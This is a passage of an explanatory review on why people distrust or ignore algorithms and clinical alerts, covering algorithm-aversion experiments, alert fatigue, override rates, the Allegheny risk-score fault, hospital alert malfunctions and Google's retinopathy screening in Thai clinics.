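*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played the role of business school admissions officers. They predicted how real past students had ranked among their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

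Some participants first saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, each with the student's true result. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how far off they were. A third group did both, so they could compare their own errors with the model's, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. The choice covered all ten students, and participants could not adjust the model's forecasts.

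Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose the model than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform them. On the ten paid forecasts, the model was off by an average of 22 percentiles and the participants by 27. The model's forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $1.78 and the participants' own $1.38, so rejecting the model cost about 40 cents, more than a fifth of the higher bonus.

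An error of 22 percentiles is large, but people also gave up on a model that had a much bigger advantage over them. In another experiment, 1,036 people online estimated where American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The model missed by about four ranks and the participants by about eight, yet seeing the model's forecasts made people less likely to choose it.

Participants in the airline experiment also had unrealistic expectations. Those with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got about 6 right, and participants got about 2. Those who had seen the model's forecasts lowered their estimate for it only to about 15.

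It was therefore reasonable for people to lower their opinion of the model. But they needed to know whether it was better than they were, and most of them still thought it was more likely than they were to produce a perfect forecast. Even among the people who thought so, 55% of those who had seen the model's forecasts chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. Seeing the model's errors reduced people's confidence in it in every experiment that tested this, while seeing their own larger errors hardly affected their confidence in themselves. Vanity can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared when people chose between the model and a stranger.

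Whether choosing the human forecaster was a bias depends on what each participant had seen. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who could compare the model with the human saw the model do better. They had no private information like the broken leg, since the model used the same facts as they did, so those who still chose the human forecaster made a mistake. The other 17% saw the human do at least as well, so choosing the human was reasonable even if it later lost them money. People who had seen only the model's forecasts had learned that it was worse than they expected, but not whether they could do better.

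The nurse is usually in this last position. The alarm's mistakes show her that it is far from perfect, but they don't show that her own judgement is better.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them another estimate, 163 pounds, and let them revise their guesses. They told some participants that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm just took an average.

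The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. If someone guesses 183 pounds, receives advice of 163, and changes her guess to 173, she has moved halfway and given the advice a weight of 50%. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. The algorithm also had more influence when people predicted the chart positions of songs, and even when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. Asked to predict the attractiveness result, 119 researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

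The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model's forecasts either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone how accurate the forecasts were. The model was chosen by 88% of participants who could pick it or another person, but by only 66% of those who could pick it or themselves. People in these experiments began with a favourable view of the algorithm, but their preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement, and it could disappear once they had seen the algorithm err.

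People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still make too little use of it. In a further experiment, some participants saw a guess by one randomly chosen person, while others saw an algorithm's estimate based on the guesses of 314 people. The best policy is to move one's own guess about halfway towards a single stranger's, because neither person is likely to be the better guesser, and nearly all the way towards an average of 314 guesses. Participants moved 24% of the way towards the stranger's guess and 34% towards the algorithm's estimate, so they fell further short of the best policy with the algorithm.

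Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in American national security, many of whom made forecasts in their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to either human or algorithmic advice, and less than the public did. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

This experiment had only three forecasting questions, too few to settle how much weight the professionals should have given the advice. On one question the advice was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance that a government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and one did so days before the deadline. Still, the professionals' behaviour resembles that of the radiologists who gave too little weight to an AI system's predictions, and it suggests that a profession's apparent distrust of algorithms may partly be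 a reluctance to take advice from anyone.

### What people expect of the system and the task

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025) pooled 163 studies with about 82,000 participants in a broader attempt to reconcile the findings. It proposes that people prefer AI to a person only if they think the AI is more capable and don't think the task needs to be tailored to an individual. According to MIT Sloan, coders tested this by rating each task on both points. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect. Otherwise, they preferred a person by 0.50, a medium effect.

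On this account, people turn against a model after seeing its mistakes because the mistakes lower their opinion of its ability. The account can also explain an apparent exception, the matchmaking experiment, since participants there were predicting a stranger's tastes and had nothing personal at stake. But the coders rated tasks rather than what each participant was thinking, and the studies differed in many other ways. The pattern therefore fits the explanation without proving that these two beliefs caused people's choices.

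A second review, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), analysed 440 results from about 76,000 participants and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent years, especially in people's judgements of how well AI performs, and it was smaller in more realistic studies. This review found the most negative responses to robots, whereas *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that people were more favourable to robots than to algorithms without a body. Results for particular kinds of AI may therefore depend on which studies a review includes.

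In these reviews, people's average reaction to algorithms is mild and seems to be changing, so a general dislike of algorithms is a poor explanation for a nurse's behaviour. The 2015 experiments are still relevant to her because she works with the alarm every day and sees its mistakes.

### The belief that one's case is different

People are particularly reluctant to use AI for their own medical care. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that AI will overlook what is distinctive about a patient. Participants who considered themselves more unusual resisted medical AI more strongly. The resistance disappeared when Longoni and colleagues described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

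In one experiment, participants chose among providers that differed in price, in accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and in whether they were human or automated. Whether the provider was human affected their choices most. Accuracy mattered slightly less, and price much less.

People can still prefer medical AI when it is better than a human provider. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, looked again at three of the experiments, which concerned skin-cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the AI. Average ratings were between 4.6 and 5.3 when the AI was slightly better than the human provider, and between 5.5 and 6.0 when it was much better.

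In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. They argue that people weigh their preference for a human against accuracy and price. Both sides therefore agree that a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh that preference. But participants' preference for a better provider was weaker when that provider was an AI than when it was another human.

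A patient who worries that a system will overlook something about him could be right. Suppose a system correctly diagnoses 87% of 1,000 patients and a doctor correctly diagnoses 81%. The system is right for 810 of the 900 ordinary patients but only 60 of the 100 patients with an unusual medical history. The doctor is equally accurate with both groups, so he is right for 81 of those 100.

If everyone uses the system, 870 patients get the right diagnosis. If everyone sees the doctor instead, believing they are unusual, only 810 do. The most correct diagnoses, 891, come when the 100 unusual patients see the doctor and the rest use the system. Believing they are unusual therefore helps the 100 patients who are right and harms the other 900.

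A kidney transplant patient who learns that nobody tested the system on transplant patients has good reason to think he may be one of the 100. A general feeling of being unique gives him no such reason, because everyone in the test was unique too, and the 87% already includes them. Seeing a doctor doesn't guarantee personal attention either, since doctors also rely on what usually happens to similar patients.

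In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, who co-wrote *AI aversion or appreciation?*, says that people have a basic desire to see themselves as distinct from others. The experiments with care for someone else fit this explanation. Other patients are just as distinctive, so people with evidence that the system overlooked individual differences should have worried about those patients too. Patients know more about their own medical history than about a stranger's, which could justify some difference in worry. It is harder to justify losing the worry because someone has described the care as personalised. If the description changes but the system does not, the new trust is as unwarranted as trust based on an attractive interface.

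A patient's resistance to an accurate system is a bias when it comes only from feeling special, but it is reasonable when the patient can name a relevant difference from other patients and has some reason to think the system handles it badly.

### Alarms that are usually false

As the base-rate calculation showed, even a good alarm system's warnings are usually false when the event is rare. Deaths in hospital are also rare, so systems that predict them have the same problem as sepsis alarms. In *Artificial Intelligence-powered tiered early warning framework addressing high false alarm rates*, Wu, Mai and colleagues (2026) propose filtering these systems' warnings.

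A nurse who knows exactly how good such an alarm is can still sensibly respond to it less, because each check takes her away from other patients. If a missed case is 10 times as bad as a check, as assumed earlier, an alarm is worth checking only if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. The first Epic sepsis model's alarms passed that threshold when researchers counted every prediction, but not when they counted only those made before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

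She can do better still if she can tell the alarms apart by their scores. Suppose 16 of 100 alarms are right. 80 of the alarms have scores barely above the threshold, and only 4 of those are right. The other 20 have high scores, and 12 of those are right.

| What the nurse does | Cost of checks | Cost of missed cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every alarm | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Checks only the 20 high scores | 20 | 40 | 60 |
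| Ignores every alarm | 0 | 160 | 160 |

The nurse who checks only the high scores is using the system well, but because she dismisses 80% of the alarms, her manager might conclude that she distrusts it. The nurse who ignores every alarm dismisses only 20 percentage points more, but her policy costs more than twice as much.

Neglect becomes blanket neglect when a nurse ignores an alarm regardless of any evidence that it is right. She ignores a score of 90 as readily as a score of 15, and an alarm for a patient who looks ill as readily as one for a patient who is eating lunch. She will also keep ignoring the alarm after the hospital installs a better version. Her low opinion of it may have been justified when she formed it, but she no longer revises it when the evidence changes. The selective nurse, by contrast, would start checking low scores if she learned that more of them were right.

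The same dismissals can also be right on one ward and wrong on another. Suppose each check counts as a loss of 1, and a missed case as a loss of 30 instead of 10. An alarm is then worth checking if its chance of being right is above about 3%, so even the low-score alarms, which are right 5% of the time, are worth checking. Checking all 100 alarms still gives a total loss of 100, while checking only the high scores gives 140. A nurse may also weigh checks and missed cases differently from her hospital, because she feels every wasted check but seldom learns what an early warning would have prevented.

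Hospital staff often use the term "alert fatigue" for two different processes that lead them to ignore or miss alarms. A nurse may learn from experience that most alarms are false and decide that they deserve less attention. Or she may hear so many that she silences them out of habit or no longer notices them. In the first case, she should eventually attend to the alarms again if they become more reliable. In the second, she could miss even an alarm that was always right, because it sounded among too many others. Only the first process is distrust, since it involves a judgement about the alarm, which can be a good one, while the second is a failure of attention.

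### An accurate tool that doctors stopped opening

People may also stop using a system even when they think it is as accurate as before. SHAKED is a decision aid that uses several large language models to suggest diagnoses and treatments for emergency department patients. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a four-week study of SHAKED published in *Nature Medicine*. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of one emergency department, and only one unit had the tool.

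According to Yesil, expert reviewers judged that 99 of 100 sampled outputs from a tool for doctors were clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no harm to patients. But doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% during the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift.

Suppose a doctor opens the tool for half of her patients at the start of a shift, which is odds of 1 to 1. If the odds fall by 28% every hour, she opens it for about 42% of patients after one hour, 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

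A more likely explanation for this pattern than distrust is that opening the tool takes time and effort, and a doctor has less of both to spare as her shift goes on. For distrust to explain it, she would have to trust the tool when she arrived, lose that trust over the day and regain it by the next morning. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, though longer queues or different kinds of patients later in a shift could produce the same figures.

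Tiredness within shifts cannot by itself explain why use fell over the four weeks, unless the shifts also became longer. The doctors may have tried the tool because it was new and then lost interest. They may also have learned that it rarely told them anything they didn't know. A clinically appropriate output can still be useless to a doctor who has already thought of it, so even a perfect score from the reviewers would not show that the tool was worth opening. One inappropriate output in a sample of 100 is also compatible with a true rate of inappropriate outputs of nearly 5%.

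Yesil reports that the odds of doctors using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations. He takes this to mean that they used it where it helped them most. If he is right, they were judging whether the tool was worth the time rather than whether it was correct.

The results for patients give little reason to think that the doctors were wrong. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes quicker in the unit with the tool, but chance could explain the difference. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reported in July much larger claims by the tool's developers, who said it had shortened admissions by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes at the Rambam hospital in Haifa. The developers may have measured different intervals or a different period.

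Low use also makes the trial hard to interpret. If doctors open a tool for fewer than half of their patients, any benefit to those patients will be diluted in the average for the whole unit. The overall comparison therefore cannot show whether the tool saves time when doctors use it. Tired doctors in their tenth hour of work have the least time for a second opinion but may also be the most likely to need one, and the comparison cannot show whether they were right to leave the tool closed.

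### What low use says about trust

Low use of a system is poor evidence that people distrust it. A doctor may never open a tool simply because she has no time. A nurse who dismisses low-score alarms may have accurate beliefs about them. In the 2015 experiments, many people rejected a model even though they thought it was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast.

High use is also weak evidence of trust, because people may only be following a rule, and physicians sometimes follow a system's advice even when it is wrong. To find out what its nurses believe, a hospital could ask them how many of the next 100 alarms they expect to be right, and compare their answers with the alarm's record. If the true number is 16 and they say 15, they already know how good the alarm is, and showing them its test results again won't make them respond more often. If they say 2, better evidence might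 correct their mistake. If they say they have no idea because they haven't looked at an alarm in months, the hospital has learned little about the alarm itself, but it now knows that nurses on the ward are not checking it.

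## Cases in which users' doubts pointed to a real defect

People may ignore a system because they are short of time or wrong about how good it is, but sometimes the system is defective. Users' doubts pointed to a defect only if the defect was real and the users were responding to it. The second condition is harder to establish. For example, independent testers found the faults in Epic's first sepsis model, but nobody knows whether the nurses who dismissed its alerts had noticed those faults. In a few other cases, researchers have compared what users did with the system's faults.

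### Risk scores with missing history

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving these workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each case, which a statistical model calculated from records of the family's past contact with child welfare, public benefits, the courts and mental-health services. One part of the model estimated the risk that the authorities would later place the child outside the home. If that estimate was 18 or more, the system marked the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

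The county later discovered that its software had been giving the model some wrong inputs. Database queries returned zeros instead of the correct values, so the calculation could omit parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, since it would be unethical to corrupt such scores on purpose. They recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the score was introduced, excluding those where the worker had no choice about investigating.

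Workers declined to investigate 34% of all the cases that the system marked for mandatory investigation and 43% of those that it marked by mistake, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. The 34% includes the mistaken cases, so the override rates for correct and mistaken labels differed by somewhat more than nine percentage points.

The difference was greater when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. If they had followed only the score, the two rates would have been the same. When a case should have been mandatory, workers investigated it at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

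The corrected score is only another estimate, so the workers' agreement with it doesn't prove that they were right. The investigations provide better evidence. Among investigated cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers accepted for services more than half of the cases with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others. These figures cover only families that the county chose to investigate, but they suggest that the workers had found families who needed help.

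The workers could do this because they still had the call and the county's records, which were correct. They had also been trained to make these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts probably helped but could not test either, and they wonder whether workers hired after the score was introduced would do as well.

There is no sign that the workers knew about the fault. Workers who ignored the score and decided from the records would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. But these workers gave the score some weight. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that it would have made mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. They seem to have combined the score with what they heard and read, which tended to contradict it when it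 was wrong.

This complicates the warning against counting the same fact twice. A worker who knew that the model used a family's history might have given that history no extra weight, assuming that the score already reflected it. But because of the fault, the model had never received some of that history. Even an accurate list of inputs would have misled her, because it would have shown only what data the model was supposed to use.

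The displayed score was usually equal or close to the correct one. A case that should have scored 17 but was shown as 18 would count as wrongly mandatory, yet it would still be high-risk, so the workers were not necessarily mistaken to investigate 57% of the wrongly mandatory cases. Some of the differences in scores came from changes in the facts of a case after the call, rather than from the fault, for instance when a different adult became the suspected perpetrator.

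Workers were also worse at noticing scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, they did not clearly treat overestimated cases differently from correctly scored ones. They may have preferred to investigate when in doubt, because missing an abused child is worse than making an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of mistakes in Maryland's sentencing recommendations that found roughly the opposite pattern. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. People may more readily reject an error that pushes them towards a decision they already want to avoid.

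The share of labels that workers followed also does not measure their trust. The score was meant to be one consideration among several, so a worker could believe it completely and still decide against an investigation because a colleague had visited the family the month before, or because the county had nobody free to go.

### Alerts that misfired

The Allegheny data show the workers' decisions but not their reasons. Hospital software often lets doctors type a reason when they override an alert. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, these comments were mainly for auditing, and the people who maintained the alerts did not routinely see them. Then a student reviewing overrides noticed that some doctors had written furious comments.

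The alerts came from hand-written rules rather than a model trained on data. One rule warned doctors if a patient was taking digoxin, a heart drug, and had a low potassium level or no recent potassium test. A doctor replied to this warning, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3". K is the symbol for potassium, and 4.3 is well above the rule's limit of 3.0. The rule misfired when the potassium field contained a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means that the blood cells in a sample have burst. After the hospital group corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

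Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. Doctors replied "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the drug database listed it under "alpha/beta blockers", a class the rule did not check. A third rule called for blood tests for patients taking cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, but did not distinguish pills from eye drops, which don't require the tests.

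Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then searched for such faults systematically. Over almost two years, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of those rules received at least ten comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments for each of the 120 rules and checked the complaints against the patients' charts and the rules' logic. They called a rule broken if they found at least one alert that contradicted its stated logic, as with carvedilol. They said a rule could be improved if they found no such alert but the rule had ignored something important in a patient's chart, as with the eye drops.

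Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken, 13 could be improved, and the comments revealed no fault in the other 45. The comments exposed faults in more than a quarter of all the rules in use. A single bad alert was enough for a rule to count as broken, so this does not mean that a quarter of the alerts were wrong.

The link between doubt and defect is stronger here than in Allegheny, because the doctors said what they thought was wrong and the researchers could check it. The doctor who mentioned carvedilol had almost identified the fault.

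The content of users' comments identified faulty rules much better than the frequency of comments did. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by the share of alerts that received a comment, 8 of the top 20 had a fault, compared with about 12 expected in a random 20. When they ranked the rules by the share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggested annoyance, 16 of the top 20 had a fault. A simple text classifier trained on comments that a researcher had sorted by hand did slightly better, with 17. The researchers developed the list of words suggesting annoyance from the same comments, so it might work less well at another hospital.

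Comments can help only if people write something useful. In two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found free text in fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". Even a meaningful comment may be unrelated to a fault. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 98 comments on an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Some doctors disagreed with the recommendation, but others said the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or that another doctor should decide.

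Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that failures that stop an alert from appearing are particularly difficult to detect. Users have no alert to override, and they may even see its absence as an improvement, whereas a broken rule that sends too many alerts will annoy somebody.

### Summarising the complaints

Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in a year, and reading them all takes time. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, could summarise them. They chose eight alerts with a total of 3,919 comments. GPT-4 wrote one summary for each alert, and two doctors each wrote their own. Five experts then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

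GPT-4's summaries averaged 3.4 for completeness, compared with 2.7 for the doctors'. For example, staff had overridden one alert, which recommended treatment to prevent blood clots, because the patient was "ambulatory" (able to walk). One doctor left this reason out and the other took it to mean that the patient was in an outpatient clinic, while GPT-4 understood it correctly. The two sets of summaries were about equally clear and accurate. In the abstract, the researchers also call GPT-4's summaries significantly more useful, but these scored 4.0 against the doctors' 3.9, a difference that did not meet the researchers' own threshold for statistical significance.

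GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models would probably miss less. But the study did not test whether the summaries helped anyone find or repair a faulty alert. A good summary of why people usually override an alert could still leave out a fault that only one doctor noticed. Suppose 499 doctors comment on a vaccine alert that the patient declined, and one comments that the patient had the vaccine yesterday. "Patients often decline" summarises the comments well but leaves out the one that might reveal a broken rule. Liu and colleagues suggest having the model also flag comments for a person to review, which would help.

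### Labels that the experts doubted

The digoxin rule was easy to check because the patient's potassium level was on file. For many scans there is no such fact to look up, and experts may disagree about the answer used to train and test a system. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf studied this problem at a major American hospital. They observed managers evaluating five machine-learning tools that had all scored highly on standard measures of accuracy. When the managers tried the tools in practice, none met their expectations.

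While looking for an explanation, the managers began to question the labels. Qualified experts had supplied the "correct" answers, and the tools were scored on how well they matched those answers. But the experts' judgements were uncertain. A radiologist who is unsure what a scan shows can look at the patient's earlier scans, read the history or ask a colleague. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "know-how" and contrast it with the "know-what" that a label records. The tools had learned the experts' conclusions but not their methods for handling doubtful cases.

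Suppose experts label 1,000 scans as showing a disease or not, and 100 of the labels are wrong. A tool agrees with the labels on 950 scans, so its maker reports 95% accuracy. If all 50 disagreements are on scans the experts got wrong, the tool is right on those 50 and on the 900 the experts got right, so its true accuracy is 95%. If all 50 are on scans the experts got right, the tool is right on only 850, and its true accuracy is 85%. The maker would report the same figure in both cases. A larger test set labelled the same way would not distinguish them, but a biopsy or a later scan might.

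The managers' doubts were reasonable, since high scores had not led to good results in practice. It is less clear that the labels caused all of the poor results, because a tool can also perform badly when it is used on different patients or produces its answer too late to be useful. Lebovitz and colleagues studied one hospital and how its managers reasoned, so their work cannot show how much of each tool's poor performance came from its labels. But it does show that a user can have a good reason to ask who decided the right answers, even when she cannot identify a wrong label.

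### True alerts shown to the wrong person

An alert can also be true and follow its rule exactly but be useless to the person who sees it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the pop-up alerts that interrupted hospital staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American health system, between January and June 2023. These alerts are rule-based, like those in Boston, and most remind staff to do something rather than predict what will happen to a patient. The study counted an alert as overridden if the person who saw it took no action in response, so a doctor who closed a reminder and did the task an hour later could still count as overriding it.

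Eleven of about 1,500 such alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. Eight had been producing overrides at a steady rate. The researchers showed them to a panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff and asked why staff were overriding them.

| Subject of the alert | Times shown | Overridden | The panel's explanation |
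|---|---|---|---|
| Home medications not verified | 303,166 | 99% | Design: appears if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished |
| Emergency department not on the treatment team | 169,922 | 97% | Design: appears when an outpatient clinician opens the record |
| Suicidal thoughts | 141,431 | 98% | Design: responds to diagnoses already on file, not the reason for admission |
| Early screening for discharge | 120,552 | 86% | Regulation: the hospital must interrupt staff to show compliance |
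| Incomplete blood transfusion record | 117,186 | 96% | Regulation: staff cannot complete the record during the visit |
| Allergies not verified | 101,397 | 98% | Workflow: appears before a nurse or pharmacist has done their part |
| Nutrition screening | 99,339 | 86% | Regulation |
| Discharge planning | 54,364 | 86% | Regulation |

A doctor who dismisses the first alert probably agrees that the medications are unverified, because she knows that the pharmacist hasn't finished yet. So better evidence that the alert is accurate would not change her response.

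A high override rate can also hide some useful alerts. Staff took no action on 98% of the alerts about suicidal thoughts, but they still acted on 2,711 of them in six months. The panel complained that the alert responded to diagnoses, such as depression, that were already on the patient's problem list, and that it suggested no action. A hospital could correct both faults without removing the alert.

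Overrides of the other three alerts had risen sharply. One of them warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, and it came to account for almost 10% of the total. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the software. But at about the same time, the Mayo Clinic had stopped requiring masks against COVID-19 except around high-risk patients.

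The change in masking cannot fully explain the overrides, because one site produced most of them. Interviews suggested other reasons. The alert originally gave infection-control administrators a list of patients to check, but later it also interrupted nurses and doctors. Nurses at the site felt that checking isolation precautions was not their job. Many of them were new, and their patients had more complex conditions than patients at other sites. The researchers recommended sending the alert silently to the administrators alone.

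The evidence linking overrides to defects is weaker here than in the Boston study. Al Wahsh and colleagues did not check individual overrides against patients' charts, and they acknowledge that the panel could not give precise details about each alert. They held focus groups and interviews about only the isolation precautions alert. They also started with the most overridden alerts and then looked for defects in them, so an alert that appeared only ten times, and that staff rightly dismissed every time, would never have reached the panel.

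### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, had problems in Thai clinics because conditions there differed from those it was built for. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retina specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, who can take up to ten weeks to reply. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system could detect signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result within ten minutes.

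In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were trying the system. Many of the nurses had welcomed it, hoping to learn from its readings and to use them as support when doctors, who one nurse said "don't believe us," dismissed the nurses' assessments.

The developers had trained the system on high-quality images and designed it to reject any photograph that was not clear enough. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean missing work and travelling a long way. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only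 ten patients in two hours.

Nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected photographs. They were particularly frustrated when they could see no disease in an image and thought the trip was unnecessary.

A poor photograph can hide disease, so a nurse who saw nothing wrong in one could have been mistaken. Most of the nurses told Beede and colleagues that they felt able to recognise the disease but not to judge its severity, and their skill varied. The system's caution was sensible if the only aim was to avoid missing disease, but the nurses also had to consider the burden a referral would place on the patient.

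Suppose the system rejects the photographs of 200 out of 1,000 patients and reads the other 800 with 95% accuracy. It then gives 760 patients a correct answer, or 76% of those who came to the clinic. If one in ten of the rejected patients needs a specialist, the other 180 travel to see one unnecessarily. The 95% figure is correct, but it excludes the 200 rejected patients, who caused the nurses the most trouble.

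The rejection rate may also have varied considerably. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for the Thai programme. A nurse at a clinic near the top of that range would have had more reason to complain than one near the bottom, although both used the same system.

The system was accurate on the images it did read. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) evaluated it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who checked the same images found 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the patients without such disease. These results are consistent with the nurses' main complaints, which were about the images the system rejected and the time it took to upload the others.

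The link between the nurses' complaints and the defect is strong, because the researchers saw the problems happen and changed the study in response. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began reviewing rejected images alongside patients' medical records, so that patients would have to travel only if a specialist thought it necessary.

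## How to tell justified doubt from mistaken doubt

In the Boston and Thai cases, researchers could find out what was wrong by reading users' complaints or watching them work. A hospital usually starts out knowing only that staff override a certain alert, say, nine times out of ten, and it has to decide whether to repair the alert or persuade staff to take it seriously.

### How much a high override rate proves

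Suppose a hospital has 1,000 different alerts, of which 100 are defective. Staff heavily override 80 of the defective alerts because they notice that something is wrong. They also heavily override 180 of the 900 sound ones for other reasons, such as lack of time. The chance that a heavily overridden alert is defective is then 80 in 260, or about 31%.

In this invented example, a heavily overridden alert is about three times as likely to be defective as an average alert, but it is still more likely to be sound. If the hospital switches off all 260 heavily overridden alerts, it loses 180 good ones. If it examines them instead, it finds 80 of its 100 defective alerts, whereas 260 alerts chosen at random would include about 26. The override rate is therefore a good way to choose which alerts to investigate, but a high rate alone does not show that an alert is defective.

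The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often staff heavily override defective alerts than sound ones. Here they do so four times as often. On a ward so busy that staff also heavily override 60% of sound alerts, the ratio falls to 1.3, and heavy overriding raises the chance of a defect from 10% to only 13%.

More evidence can help settle whether an alert is defective if it is independent. If angry comments are also four times as common on defective alerts, whatever the override rate, then an alert with both heavy overrides and angry comments has a 64% chance of being defective. But heavy overrides in a second ward may add no evidence, because a shortage of nurses could explain the overrides in both wards.

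Hospitals can also miscount overrides. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) studied prescription warnings in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. The warnings didn't require a response. In an earlier study, the researchers had counted an override whenever the computer log showed that a doctor left the order unchanged, and they found an override rate of 62%. When they read patients' charts for the new study, they found that many doctors had deleted an order after a warning and then entered it again within 48 hours, and the rate was 93%. Part of the difference arose because the new study chose 20 warnings that doctors often overrode, and the hospital had also changed the supplier of its drug rules.

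### Reviewing overrides one at a time

Experts can judge whether each override was right instead of counting overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. In the studies that judged overrides, the reviewers were mostly pharmacists and doctors, who checked them against patients' charts and published guidelines. They might accept an override of a dose warning, for example, if the patient had already tolerated that dose. Across the studies, staff overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

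| Subject of the alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

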